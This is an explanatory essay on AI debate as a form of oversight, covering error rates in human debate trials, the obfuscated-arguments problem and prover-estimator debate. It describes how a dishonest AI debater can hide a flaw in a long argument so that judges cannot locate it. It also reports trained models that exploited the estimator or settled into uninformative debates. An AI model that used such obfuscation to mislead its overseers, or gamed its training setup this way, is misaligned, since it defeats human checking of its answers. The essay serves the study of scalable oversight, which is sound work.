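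How errors affect the final verdict also depends on how the steps combine. Ought's rule rejects an argument if any step is weak. With one judge per step, a sound ten-step argument passes only 60% of the time. An argument with one bad step passes only if the judges miss that step and accept the other nine, which happens about 3% of the time. Most mistakes are therefore rejections of good arguments. The same pattern appears in Ought's results, partly because Ought chose its settings to avoid false acceptances. In those results, 14 of 24 true claims were rejected and only one of 25 false claims was accepted.

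In the structured debates at OpenAI, the judge decides only the last round, so the judge's errors don't accumulate. But the honest debater has to choose the right branch in every round. A debater who chooses correctly 95% of the time will get all ten rounds right in only about 60% of ten-round debates.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes the honest debater can only guess where an argument goes wrong, because of the obfuscated arguments problem mentioned in the previous section. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on further trials with human debaters, describes a dishonest debater who presents a long argument with very few flaws. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are.

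Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, which are extremely hard to find. Suppose the dishonest debater says it is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, so the debater splits the range from 2 to the square root in half and claims that each half contains no factor. One of these two claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which.

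The debaters can keep dividing the range this way. Ten divisions produce 1,024 pieces, and if the dishonest debater has chosen the dividing points well, each piece is equally likely to contain the factor. An honest debater who guesses a branch each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the right piece. In every other case, the judge checks a claim by the dishonest debater and finds it true.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is hard. They are more worried about arguments in ordinary language, which they managed to construct for all the physics questions they were studying. To defend a false answer, a debater picks a related subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then argues that it is true and that it implies the answer. At least one of these statements must be wrong, but it is hard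 to tell which. Repeatedly splitting both statements in the same way spreads the doubt over more and more pieces.

A sound argument can look almost the same to the judge as a flawed one. It may also have a thousand steps, and the dishonest debater can say that one of them is probably wrong without knowing which. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because nearly every step is correct in both arguments. Judges' own mistakes add to the problem. A judge who is wrong 5% of the time would reject about 51 of the 1,023 sound steps in the flawed argument, and couldn't tell the one real flaw from these false alarms.

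Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few flaws. This excludes much of what experts know. A physicist may sense from experience which approach will work but be unable to justify it to a layperson step by step. In the discussion of the post, Barnes adds that iterated amplification has an equivalent weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model can't answer, and the split can look good unless someone unpacks the whole tree of subquestions.

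### Giving every part a probability

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which nobody has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, argues for an answer, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers a question, and the estimator states how likely each possible answer is.
2. The prover splits its claim into subclaims.
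3. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, and says how the subclaims depend on each other.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The debate continues with that subclaim, until a human judge checks the last one.

The prover earns points by predicting the direction of the estimator's mistakes. In the last round,

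prover's gain = direction × (truth − estimator's probability)

Direction is +1 if the prover said "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". Truth is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In earlier rounds, the estimator's new probabilities replace the judge's verdict, so the prover gains by exposing a contradiction between the old estimate and the new ones.

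Suppose the prover claims that RSA-2048 is prime and presents all 1,024 pieces at once. The estimator runs the quick test and finds that the claim is almost certainly false. It predicts that exactly one piece is wrong and gives each piece a 1,023/1,024 probability of being correct. If the prover picks a piece at random and claims that its probability is too low, it gains 1/1,024 of a point in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point in the other. The average gain is zero, as it is if the prover claims "too high". The prover therefore gains nothing on average from a flaw it can't locate.

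The prover also receives a reward at the start that depends on the probability the estimator assigns to its answer. A false answer earns almost nothing if the estimator is honest. If the estimator instead gives a true answer a low probability, an honest prover can keep choosing the part with the largest error. Eventually the estimator must either contradict its earlier estimate or have the human judge check a wrong one. Rewards grow each round, so the prover's gain at that point outweighs any earlier losses.

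### When the guarantee holds

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If every subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, then

chance that the main claim is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong before the drug lost its majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. When an argument needs all of its 1,024 parts to be true, ρ is 1,024, and a 0.1% doubt about each part could overturn the conclusion.

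Stability also affects how long training takes. Suppose every claim rests on 12 subclaims and the argument has five levels. If the opponent picked branches at random, developers would need about 250,000 (12⁵) debates to see one that exposed a flaw. With a ρ of 4, prover–estimator debate needs on the order of 1,000 (4⁵) debates for a useful training signal.

The estimator can defeat a correct argument if that argument is unstable and no stable one is available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their method can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one. They prefer to reject both, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by choosing an unstable argument.

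They also prove that the estimator needs only moderately more computation than the prover, but the upper limit in their proof grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 69 billion for twelve. A real estimator may need far less computation, but the proven limit is low only when each claim has few subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability differently.

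Barnes, commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), admired the mathematics but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She said that the method doesn't solve the examples in her original report and that its stability condition rules out arguments in which every step must be right. The corrected definition does allow such arguments, but with ρ equal to the number of parts, the method has no advantage over picking branches at random. Irving agreed that the method leaves the practical problem open and said he hoped for more experiments with people.

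The guarantee has other conditions. The prover must be able to answer its own subclaims correctly, and the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows. The human judge must be right about the last subclaim, and Irving acknowledges that systematic human errors could undermine the method. The theorem also assumes that training leads both systems to play well.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested that last condition in what they describe as the first complete trial of the method with trained language models. Both roles started from a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. The models debated reading questions about long passages, and stronger language models replaced the human judge. Guan and Hou report that training consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into debates that revealed nothing.

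Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't merely due to small scale, but a model this small is a poor test of that. Before training, the estimator sometimes didn't give a valid probability. They also trained it directly to match the stronger models' verdicts, not on the points it lost to the prover. Their result shows that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee success in training, but it provides little evidence about how larger models would do.

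Barnes would like future experiments to use well-trained human judges who study each case closely. She wants to know whether they reach the right answer very reliably, and thinks a statistically significant improvement over a baseline is too low a standard.
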